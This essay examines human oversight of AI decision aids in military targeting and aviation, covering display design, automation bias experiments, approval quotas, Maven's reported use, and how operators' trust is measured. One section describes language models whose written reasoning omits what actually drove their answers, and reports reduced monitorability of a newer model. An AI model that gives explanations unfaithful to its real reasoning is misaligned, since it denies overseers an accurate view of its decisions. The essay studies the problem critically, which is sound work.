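An earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft had a better result. Its software was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low, so pilots were usually right to reject low-confidence advice. Pilots who saw the software's current confidence followed bad advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But some rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was correct.

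How the system presents its reliability also matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, although it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. They also cite an air traffic study in which a graphical display of the uncertainty in each aircraft's speed and heading worked better than the system's own probability estimate. Such a display lets a controller see which information is doubtful.

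One recommendation is to state the chance of mission success rather than the chance of failure. People facing a likely loss tend to gamble, so stating the chance of failure could make a risky plan look more attractive than it should. A line such as "Of ten such flights, eight arrive on time and two don't" gives both chances.

### Correct data on the wrong screen

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had the Aegis air defence system. Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, and the ship's data tapes show it climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral Fogarty, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding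 the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that the system had worked as designed. It judged that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's track but not its altitude, which appeared only as a number among other figures on a smaller readout. To tell from such a number whether an aircraft is climbing, someone has to read 9,200 feet, remember it, and compare it with the 10,400 feet that appears some seconds later. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a surface battle for much of that time. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for better displays so that a commander would not have to look away and work out for himself whether an aircraft was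 climbing or descending.

An identification code also misled the crew because they didn't know where it had come from. An operator picked up the code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigation concluded that he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport the airliner had taken off from, which military aircraft also used. If the display had shown that the code came from the airport, he might have realised that it didn't belong to the aircraft approaching the ship.

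Better displays might not have saved the airliner. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to distort what they saw, and people in that state can also misread an arrow. But the word "climbing" in large letters beside the track is harder to misreport than an altitude that someone has to compare with an earlier one to tell whether the aircraft is climbing.

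### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain a recommendation in clear prose, which makes it attractive for level 2. But the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. The model generates text a piece at a time, through calculations that the text does not record. If an officer asks afterwards why it chose the northern route, it generates a plausible justification, but nothing ensures that this matches the earlier calculations. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model takes in its own text as it goes, but that reasoning may leave out other influences.

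*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but the problem remains. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports reduced monitorability, which broadly means observers can learn less about what the model is doing from its written reasoning.

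An officer in a headquarters might include a remark in a request, such as "we think the launcher is in the barn". The model could then identify the barn as the site partly because of that remark, but cite only tyre tracks in the image. The officer would take the answer as independent confirmation, although it partly repeated the officer's own guess.

Testers can check what influenced a model's recommendation by changing the input. For example, a model might recommend a northern route and cite a radar report as the reason. If testers delete the report, run the request several times and still get the northern route, the report probably wasn't decisive. Operators rarely have time for this, so their screen should link each factual claim to the original report or image, with its time and source. They can then check the claim without relying on the model's explanation.

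### Deciding where each item goes

A design team can begin with the errors that would do the most harm. For the drone, the radar might have gone, the wind might be stronger than forecast, or the software might have picked the wrong bridge. For each error, the team looks for information that would differ if the error had occurred, and times how long an operator takes to read and understand it.

An item should always be visible if it could reverse the decision, the operator can absorb it in the time available, and nothing else would prompt the operator to ask for it. An item can appear on request if the operator will know when it is needed and have time to open it. Material that takes longer to read, or that makes sense only across many cases, belongs in training and review.

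| Placement | Items for the drone route |
|---|---|
| Always visible | The route and destination, the arrival time against the deadline, who has control, and warnings about old data, silent sensors or untested conditions |
| On request | The case against the direct route, the original radar report, rival interpretations, and what the drone will do if it loses its link |
| Training and review | The full calculation, stated confidence against actual accuracy by terrain and weather, and any reasoning a language model wrote |

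Operators may not ask for information they don't suspect they need. Tatasciore and colleagues let participants decide on each mission whether to use the fuller display. They chose it on 41% of missions, more often when the mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. If the radar report is out of date, the system should therefore warn the operator without being asked.

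The system can start showing a hidden item when circumstances change. For example, it can hide the age of the radar report until it passes a limit, say two hours, and then display it as a warning. The limit should be long enough that the warning isn't on nearly all the time.

Operators are better off asking some questions about a system before the mission, because they may not have time during it. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, give the example of a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy, who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. They want developers to build in "what-if" questions. In training, a driver could ask about a fallen tree, a crater and a parked car, and then see whether the vehicle behaves as predicted.

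The team should then test the display with crews, using realistic cases in which some recommendations are known to be wrong. An item should stay if it helps crews reject more of the bad recommendations without rejecting many more of the good ones, and they still decide in time. If crews only become faster or more trusting, the item may be making them more likely to agree with the system even when it is wrong.

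Finally, the system should record what was on each screen as well as what its sensors measured. The *Vincennes* tapes let investigators establish that the aircraft had been climbing. To find out why an operator missed something, investigators also need to know whether it was on that operator's screen, how prominent it was, and how long it stayed there.

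## Making approval of a recommendation a real decision

A good display doesn't guarantee that an officer will make a real decision. Suppose software recommends striking a warehouse because it detected rocket launchers there in a photograph, and the screen warns that the photograph is two days old. If the officer has to approve twenty strikes by noon and this is the nineteenth, the warning may make no difference.

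For the approval to be a deliberate choice, the officer needs information that would look different if the warehouse held grain, and enough time to examine it. The officer also needs a real alternative, such as sending a drone to take a new photograph. The officer must have the authority to stop the strike by refusing, rather than just pass the file to a colleague who will approve it, and must not be penalized for refusing.

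The penalty for refusing a recommendation need not be formal. If a commander questions every refusal and never questions an approval, approving is safer for anyone who wants promotion. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 took the risk of not telling his superiors about an apparent American missile launch, which proved to be a false alarm. An approval process that works only when the reviewer is as brave as Petrov will often fail.

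### How a choice turns into assent

Suppose the screen shows only the top-ranked target, the warehouse, with a score of 0.91. The officer can judge whether it looks plausible, but not whether striking it is better than striking the second-ranked target or striking nothing. If the aircraft are already in the air, refusing means bringing them home with their bombs and explaining why.

More options help if they differ in ways that matter. *Who is controlling whom?* describes an imagined defence against a drone carrying a bomb towards a sports stadium. Bringing the drone down anywhere will probably hurt somebody, so an AI system calculates crash sites where it expects little harm and picks one. The operator can confirm that site or choose another. This is a real alternative, because the operator can reject the AI's choice and still keep the drone from reaching the stadium.

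But the operator still depends on the software for the list of acceptable sites. If the software's population data leave out a weekly street market, the list may show the market as an empty square. An article in War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A long list also takes time to check. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot who gets a rapid list of targets from an accompanying drone might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. The risk is greater if one press of a button approves the whole list.

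The question on the screen can also leave out the best reason for refusing. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical lawful strike on a correctly identified enemy commander who is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks, but an officer who is asked only whether the target is the right man has to answer yes.

When an answer is preselected, doing nothing counts as approval. If the box marked "military target" is already ticked, an officer who studied the file for ten minutes leaves the same record as one who never opened it.

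A quota can force an officer to approve unsound strikes even if the officer judges every recommendation correctly. If an officer receives 50 recommendations, of which 35 are sound, and has to approve 40, at least five of the approved strikes will be unsound. A daily target for strikes has the same effect if the software doesn't produce enough sound recommendations to meet it. Accounts of Israel's use of Lavender conflict, but according to Keating, +972 Magazine reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. At a 10% error rate, someone who approved a list of 200 names without checking would approve about 20 mistakes.

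### What people do when an AI disagrees with them

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

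The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs, but not that it was agreeing and disagreeing at random.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
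| Final identification correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online group's final answers were less accurate than chance. This could happen because people's first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answers.

The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid had no more influence than a projection of it. Online, people changed their identification in about 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text. Removing a human-like face or voice from a targeting system would therefore probably do little to prevent over-reliance.

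These participants had most of what a deliberate choice requires. They could look at the final image for as long as they liked, hold fire, and overrule the robot without penalty. But they had no way to check the robot, because the image no longer had its mark and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. It was reasonable to follow a robot they believed was better at the task, but they had no good evidence that it was.

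In the laboratory, people who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it (about 48%) than they had been in their first answer (about 49%).

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't resemble real military target identification and that future work should include people with relevant expertise. Their adviser also answered at random, which makes it far worse than anything an armed force should field. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people defer when they can't check a recommendation than of how often a trained analyst would defer.

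Horowitz and Kahn used a larger and more varied sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did the same timed aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets did later. In most of the ten rounds, an AI or human adviser gave advice that was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because random advice contradicts a person half the time, they changed their answer in at most 46% of disagreements. The chance of changing after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance of changing by less than two percentage points.

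The researchers interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. They think a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it too much, and more knowledge corrects this. They may be right, but the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so fewer changes do not necessarily mean better judgment.

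The upper end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. In practice rounds without a time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, which gave many of them good reason to want advice.

Comparable experiments with serving personnel are hard to find. Kahn and colleagues describe their West Point study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the researchers considered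 only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores but can't account for every other difference, such as the three years between the two surveys.

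The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But the 45% is poor evidence that cadets distrust good advice, because it probably includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. If it had left out the rounds in which the AI agreed, only about half would remain.

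### The Iran war and the Chinese ship

The Maven targeting software combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. US Central Command has said that it struck a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that AI helped cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds, but it has not named Maven. Separate reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson identifies the system as Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude. Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson points out that the number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI".

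| | Established | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Iran war | Central Command says it used AI tools | The tools included Maven and Claude | How many targets the software nominated |
| The school in Minab | A strike on the first day hit the school | Outdated data was the likely cause | Whether Maven nominated the school |
| The Chinese ship | CNN published its account on 18 September 2026 | A false AI-assisted report nearly led to a boarding | How the analyst used AI, and how anyone found the error |

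Most of the people killed in Minab were children, according to Keating. He also cites a Bloomberg report that Palantir, which makes Maven, later upgraded the system so that it reviews its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The upgrade is consistent with Maven having nominated the school but doesn't establish it, because Palantir could have fixed a weakness that the investigation exposed even if people had picked the target.

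Maven might have nominated the school, moved an existing entry up a list, or only displayed an entry that people had already approved. Each possibility would need a different remedy. Better image recognition might prevent a false nomination, but it wouldn't fix a years-old entry that nobody had rechecked. To address that, the military could make approvals expire unless someone confirms them with recent evidence.

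CNN reported that US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources said military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source believed the incident almost started a war.

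Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but he also says CNN did not explain how the analyst used the AI. The analyst might have trusted a false summary, asked a badly worded question, or ignored a warning. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. If the analyst's report didn't mention the AI, the officers approving the boarding would have had no particular reason to ask for the original records.

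### Somalia and the limits of a before-and-after comparison

On 18 November 2026 Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from airstrikes, published *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia. Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI to its targeting there, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm. He dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017, relying on Manson's book.

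The timing alone can't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes was also rising, from 48 during Barack Obama's eight years as president to 63 in 2019 alone, according to Common Dreams' *At Least 12 Somali Civilians—Including 8 Children—Killed in Suspected US Airstrikes*. If 5 of 30 strikes harm civilians in one year and 10 of 60 do in the next, the number of harmful strikes doubles but the risk per strike stays the same. However, if Maven made more strikes possible by finding more targets, it would have partly caused the extra harm. A fair analysis would have to examine both the risk per strike and why the number of strikes rose.

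Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of civilian harm commanders may accept. Looser rules could increase deaths without any change in the software.

The casualty figures are also small and disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, so one bad strike can change a year's total considerably. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations.

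Nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, because the number of Maven-aided strikes is classified, and the military may not be able to either. Airwars (2026) reported in March that a spokesperson had said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes used AI. Airwars had been investigating a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. This evidence is good reason to doubt any confident claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but it is not enough to conclude that Maven made them more dangerous.

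Shabibi also describes a single strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people inside were not enemies. An approval screen should show a detection separately from any evidence that the people detected are enemies, so that the operator doesn't treat a correct detection as a reason to fire.

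### Remedies and their costs

The evidence is mixed on having reviewers record a judgment before they see the machine's, which is a popular remedy. The earlier experiment that withheld AI advice until people had answered supports it. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most of them still changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

The remedy would probably work better if a disagreement triggered a search for new evidence instead of a second guess. The reviewer could also record their confidence. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, people who kept their answer had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. A colleague could therefore review cases where the reviewer's confidence is low.

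To record a judgment first, reviewers need the original images and time to study them. This step can reveal targets that the software wrongly left off the list only if reviewers also examine some of the rejected cases. As an alternative, Holbrook and colleagues suggest showing the AI's advice only when the person asks for it. This could suit an analyst with an afternoon to study a building, but a missile warning should appear without anyone asking for it.

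The strongest remedy for the ship error and for an outdated target list is to check the recommendation against a source it didn't rely on. Three reports of launchers in a warehouse count as one if they all come from the same informant. Records from the port where the ship loaded might have provided an independent check, but asking the same AI tool whether its report was accurate would not have. Software that re-reviews its own intelligence, as Palantir's upgrade reportedly does, can catch an old entry only if newer information is already in the system.

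The War on the Rocks article acknowledges that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. A commander could therefore require an independent source only when a mistake would be grave and the decision can wait. Boarding a Chinese ship or bombing a fixed building would usually qualify. Striking a vehicle that is about to fire a rocket might not, although a mistake there could also kill civilians.

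Requiring a written reason forces some thought but can quickly become routine. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 1,000 recommendations take more than eight hours of staff time, and tired reviewers will start pasting in "valid military target". It is better to ask reviewers "What evidence supports this target, apart from the software's recommendation?" because a reviewer who can't answer has no independent basis for approving. This question should appear before an approval, since requiring reasons only for refusals makes refusing harder than approving.

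Software can also be made to explain its recommendations, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations could make misplaced trust more likely. The best ways to reduce automation bias in that research made people engage critically with the output and verify it for themselves.

Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and neither button should be preselected. A third button, "not enough information", should send the case to someone who can get more. Commanders can remove some of the penalty for refusing by reviewing a random sample of approvals and refusals in the same way. But making refusal easier also makes it easier to refuse without thinking. If reviewers refuse one in ten of 900 sound recommendations, they lose 90 legitimate targets, some of which may go on to attack people. In air defence, a wrong refusal may get the crew killed.

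A second reviewer helps most when the two people's mistakes are independent. If each reviewer misses 30% of bad recommendations, both will miss only 9% when their mistakes are unrelated, but they may both miss nearly all of the same 30% when they look at the same outdated photograph. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's answer, and should ideally use a different source. Adding a second review means the unit needs twice as many reviewers, or each reviewer has half as long for each case. People may also take less care when they know someone else will check.

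The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a second reviewer that constantly challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This would be quicker than adding human reviewers and could catch errors they overlook, such as a conflict with a ceasefire. But if the second AI relies on the same false records as the first, it probably won't flag the resulting errors, and a tired officer might take the lack of a warning as clearance. The second AI should have access to other records, and the screen should show which ones it checked.

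The easiest remedy is to record whether software nominated, ranked or only displayed each target. This won't stop a bad strike, but it would let the military say what role software played, which it reportedly couldn't do when asked about Iraq. It would also let investigators find every other approval that relied on the same faulty data.

### The objection that people also make mistakes

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people also kill civilians by mistake without AI. War on the Rocks mentions the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of a crew rejecting a correct output. They write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the Navy's inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis's altitude data were right.

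Human intervention can also make a good system perform worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

These examples are a good reason to use AI where it performs better than people, but they don't show that its recommendations need no proper review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts working alone would get 150 of 1,000 targets wrong and the software gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who approves everything allows all 100 wrong strikes. A reviewer with time and independent evidence catches 40 of the software's errors but also rejects 45 of its 900 correct recommendations, which leaves 60 wrong strikes and 45 missed targets.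 The analysts' higher error rate is a reason to use the software, but a commander still has to decide whether preventing 40 wrong strikes is worth missing 45 targets.

Software can also spread one mistake much further than a single analyst could. If it confuses a common type of grain silo with a missile launcher, it may do so in every village on the same day. People share mistakes too, especially when they all use the same outdated list, so adding another person to an approval chain helps little unless that person can consult a different source.

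Unlike most targeting, the catapult launch is nearly the same each time, engineers can test it repeatedly, and the right outcome is clear. If tests of a military task show that human approval worsens the results, commanders should remove the approval step and treat the system as autonomous. If they keep the step for appearances, the operator may get the blame for a decision that nobody expected them to make.

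## Measuring whether operators' trust is right

A commander who keeps a human approval step needs to know whether the people approving can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Operators' trust ratings and the share of recommendations they accept are the easiest data to collect, but neither measures calibration, because neither accounts for whether the recommendations were right. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 suits a system that is almost always correct but is dangerous for one that is wrong a third of the time. If 10 recommendations in 100 are wrong, an operator who rejects only those 10 has the same 90% acceptance rate as one who approves all 10 and rejects 10 good ones.

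### Two operators with the same machine

Suppose a hypothetical AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two operators each review all 100. An operator who rejects a wrong recommendation corrects a mistake, but one who rejects a correct recommendation introduces an error. Over-reliance here means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

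| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 90) | 88 | 85 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 8 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 96% | 88% |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Team's score out of 100 | 90 | 92 |

Operator A corrects two of the machine's errors but wrongly overrides two good recommendations, so the team does no better than the machine alone. Operator B corrects seven errors and wrongly overrides five good recommendations, a net gain of two. An evaluator who treated acceptance as a sign of success would prefer A, because A accepts more of the machine's recommendations.

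B's lead is small, and it depends on the assumption about rejections. If B spots seven wrong recommendations but finds the right answer for only five of them, the team scores 90. B's lead also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A approves five more wrong recommendations than B, and B refuses three more correct ones than A, so B is the better operator unless refusing a correct recommendation does more than five thirds as much harm as approving a wrong one. That could be true for incoming missiles, but it probably isn't for a list of buildings.

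Published over-reliance rates are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. Suppose operator A gave a first answer to every case and got 75 right, including five of the ten on which the AI was wrong. A then switched to the AI's wrong answer on three of those five, and also accepted the AI's wrong answer on the other five of the ten. A's over-reliance rate is 80% if the evaluator divides all eight accepted errors by the ten cases the AI got wrong. Counting only the three switches, it is 60% if the evaluator divides by A's five right first answers on those ten cases, and 4% if the evaluator divides by all 75 right first answers.

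*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses a rate of this last kind. In its question-answering game, AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases they had first answered correctly. This low rate can't be compared with A's 80%.

First answers are still worth collecting because they separate the errors people make on their own from those they make by deferring to the machine. A made five of the machine's errors before seeing its advice and only three by deferring to it. More scepticism might prevent those three, but A would need better evidence or more skill to avoid the other five. However, giving a first answer can change how people use the advice, so a crew that normally sees the recommendation straight away may do worse in service than in the test.

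### Why tests need planted errors

Ten wrong recommendations are too few to measure over-reliance well. B accepted three of ten, but B's true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, and A's from 44% to 97%. If each operator saw 50 errors and accepted the same percentages as before, the ranges would shrink to about 18–45% for B and 66–90% for A, and would no longer overlap. If the system is right 99% of the time, testers would need about 5,000 ordinary cases to get 50 errors, so planting errors is much quicker.

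Planting errors makes the machine seem less reliable than it is, which can make crews more careful. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which pilots watched four simulated drones in each of six scenarios, four of which included an unreliable drone. If one drone in six misbehaves during a test but only one in a thousand does in service, the test will probably overstate how closely pilots watch in service. Testers can reduce the problem by giving each of 25 crews a long session with two planted errors, instead of giving all 50 errors to one crew.

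The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls for testing advice with systematic errors present. If a classifier tends to mistake grain silos for missile launchers, testers should plant silos labelled as launchers, because a hospital labelled as a tank would be too easy to catch. Testers should also include some correct recommendations that look odd, or a crew could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

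Tests of crews that use two AI tools should include some cases where both tools make the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the rate at which teams abandoned right answers rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

Records from real operations can't replace these tests. If an officer refuses to strike a building, reviewers may never learn what was inside, and then they can't tell from the log whether the refusal was right.

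### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What operators say they feel about the system | They may act differently, and the score ignores how good the system is |
| Acceptance record | How often operators follow the system | It mixes good and bad recommendations |
| Override record | When operators step in | They may step in from impatience or habit, or fail to step in when they should |
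| Gaze | Where operators look, and for how long | Looking isn't understanding, and looking away may be justified |
| Heart rate and similar signals | Arousal, effort or stress | Danger and excitement have the same effects as distrust |

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested whether trust questionnaires predict behaviour. Seventeen Army aviators did the same four tasks as in the earlier hand-over experiment, in four trials of about five minutes each. Software that could take over these tasks was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two. Aviators could switch it on whenever they liked or when a prompt suggested it. They rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this software after each trial.

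Neither rating predicted how much the aviators used the software, which depended more on the situation. They accepted prompts more often when their workload was high, and handed over the joystick and fuel tasks more readily than other tasks.

They also used the software at similar rates whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, which looks like poor calibration. But five minutes may be too short to notice the difference, and a study of 17 people could miss a modest effect. Using the software may also have been the right choice both times. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, gives a definition, borrowed from Okamura and Yamada, that compares the machine with the person:

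*over-trust: believed reliability of machine > person's own reliability > machine's actual reliability*

*under-trust: believed reliability of machine < person's own reliability < machine's actual reliability*

By this definition, misjudging the machine matters only when it leads someone to pick the worse performer. An overloaded aviator who would get 60% of the radio calls right alone should hand the radio over at either level of reliability. The definition fits a choice between doing a task and delegating it, but it fits approval less well because a supervisor can both use the machine's answer and check it.

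Override records can mislead even when they are complete. Wang and colleagues describe a test pilot who sometimes taxied an optionally piloted aircraft by hand because its software accelerated and braked too gently. The pilot was impatient, but a log would have recorded the same event if the pilot had distrusted the software. Wang and colleagues also suggest that people step in when a situation demands more trust than they have. Take-off and landing demanded more trust, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch during both. A pilot might therefore override more often on landing without trusting the aircraft any less.

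Their trust curves are illustrations more than measurements, since five crew members reconstructed them later from video and flight data.

*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) proposes another measure based on overrides, hours per disengagement, for combat aircraft, by analogy with miles per disengagement for self-driving cars. Suppose an autopilot needs correcting ten times in 100 hours. A vigilant pilot disengages it 12 times, or once every 8.3 hours, while a complacent one disengages it four times, or once every 25 hours, so the same autopilot scores three times as high with the complacent pilot. Evaluators need to know how many disengagements were necessary and how many necessary ones the pilot missed.

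Gaze and bodily signals can be measured without interrupting the operator. Gaze can reveal that an officer never looked at a warning. If the officer did look, it can't show whether they understood the warning or how much looking was enough, a problem that also arose in the hand-over experiment. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their analysis because these reflect stress more directly than trust.

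### Air Combat Evolution

The best-known attempt to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which AI flew a fighter in mock dogfights. In one of its methods, the AI flew the dogfight while the pilot managed a wider mission, and sensors in the helmet tracked the pilot's eyes. The reasoning was that a pilot who trusted the AI would attend to the mission, while one who didn't would keep checking the flying.

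The company SoarTech led the first phase of the trust work, with support from organisations including Collins Aerospace and the University of Iowa. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the team modelled trust from physiological data and how pilots used the system. The next step, not yet taken, was to compare that trust with what the AI could do.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a live-flight experiment by researchers from Iowa and Collins. Nine pilots flew nine dogfight scenarios while doing a mission-management task. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the autonomy, how often they checked it, and how hard they were working. They validated these signals against ordinary trust questionnaires, but left it to future work to sort the measured trust into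 appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust. Signals that agree with questionnaires also share their weakness as a guide to behaviour.

A later experiment, part-funded by ACE, tested an aid meant to help pilots divide their attention well. Smith and Schnell (2026) report in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* that trust and task performance rose and workload fell with the aid. However, higher trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. To test calibration, researchers would have to make the autonomy fly badly at times and see whether pilots noticed sooner with the aid.

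In 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a human pilot aboard for safety. According to Breaking Defense, officials said the agents performed well in general but withheld details such as their win-loss ratio on national security grounds. No published ACE result appears to show whether pilots trusted the AI too much, too little or about right. Even with the pilots' trust scores, outsiders couldn't judge this without the AI's record.

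### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

Scielzo and Lin (2025) did vary the machine's accuracy in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each of four missions had five possible targets, some of them decoys. A tablet gave a confidence score for each target, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some scores misleading. Participants could check the data from each aircraft, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right. They also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, and the tablet blinked if they went 45 seconds without doing so.

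Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with bad or initially bad ones, so trust followed performance to some extent. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy early in a mission anchored trust, which did not change significantly when accuracy changed later.

If this is right, a system that starts well and then degrades is especially dangerous. But the evidence is thin, because it comes mainly from comparing whole missions, and a mission that began with good recommendations may also have had more good ones overall. The paper also describes two missions inconsistently. In the results section, one of them has three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, but in the design table all five are bad.

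The link between trust and performance is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. The results show no significant relationship between the live trust ratings and performance, although the discussion describes both trust measures as related to it. Trust scores from the questionnaire after each mission did correlate with identifying targets correctly (r = 0.41) and following recommendations (r = 0.48). However, accurate recommendations would raise both trust and performance, so these correlations don't show that trusting the system improved performance.

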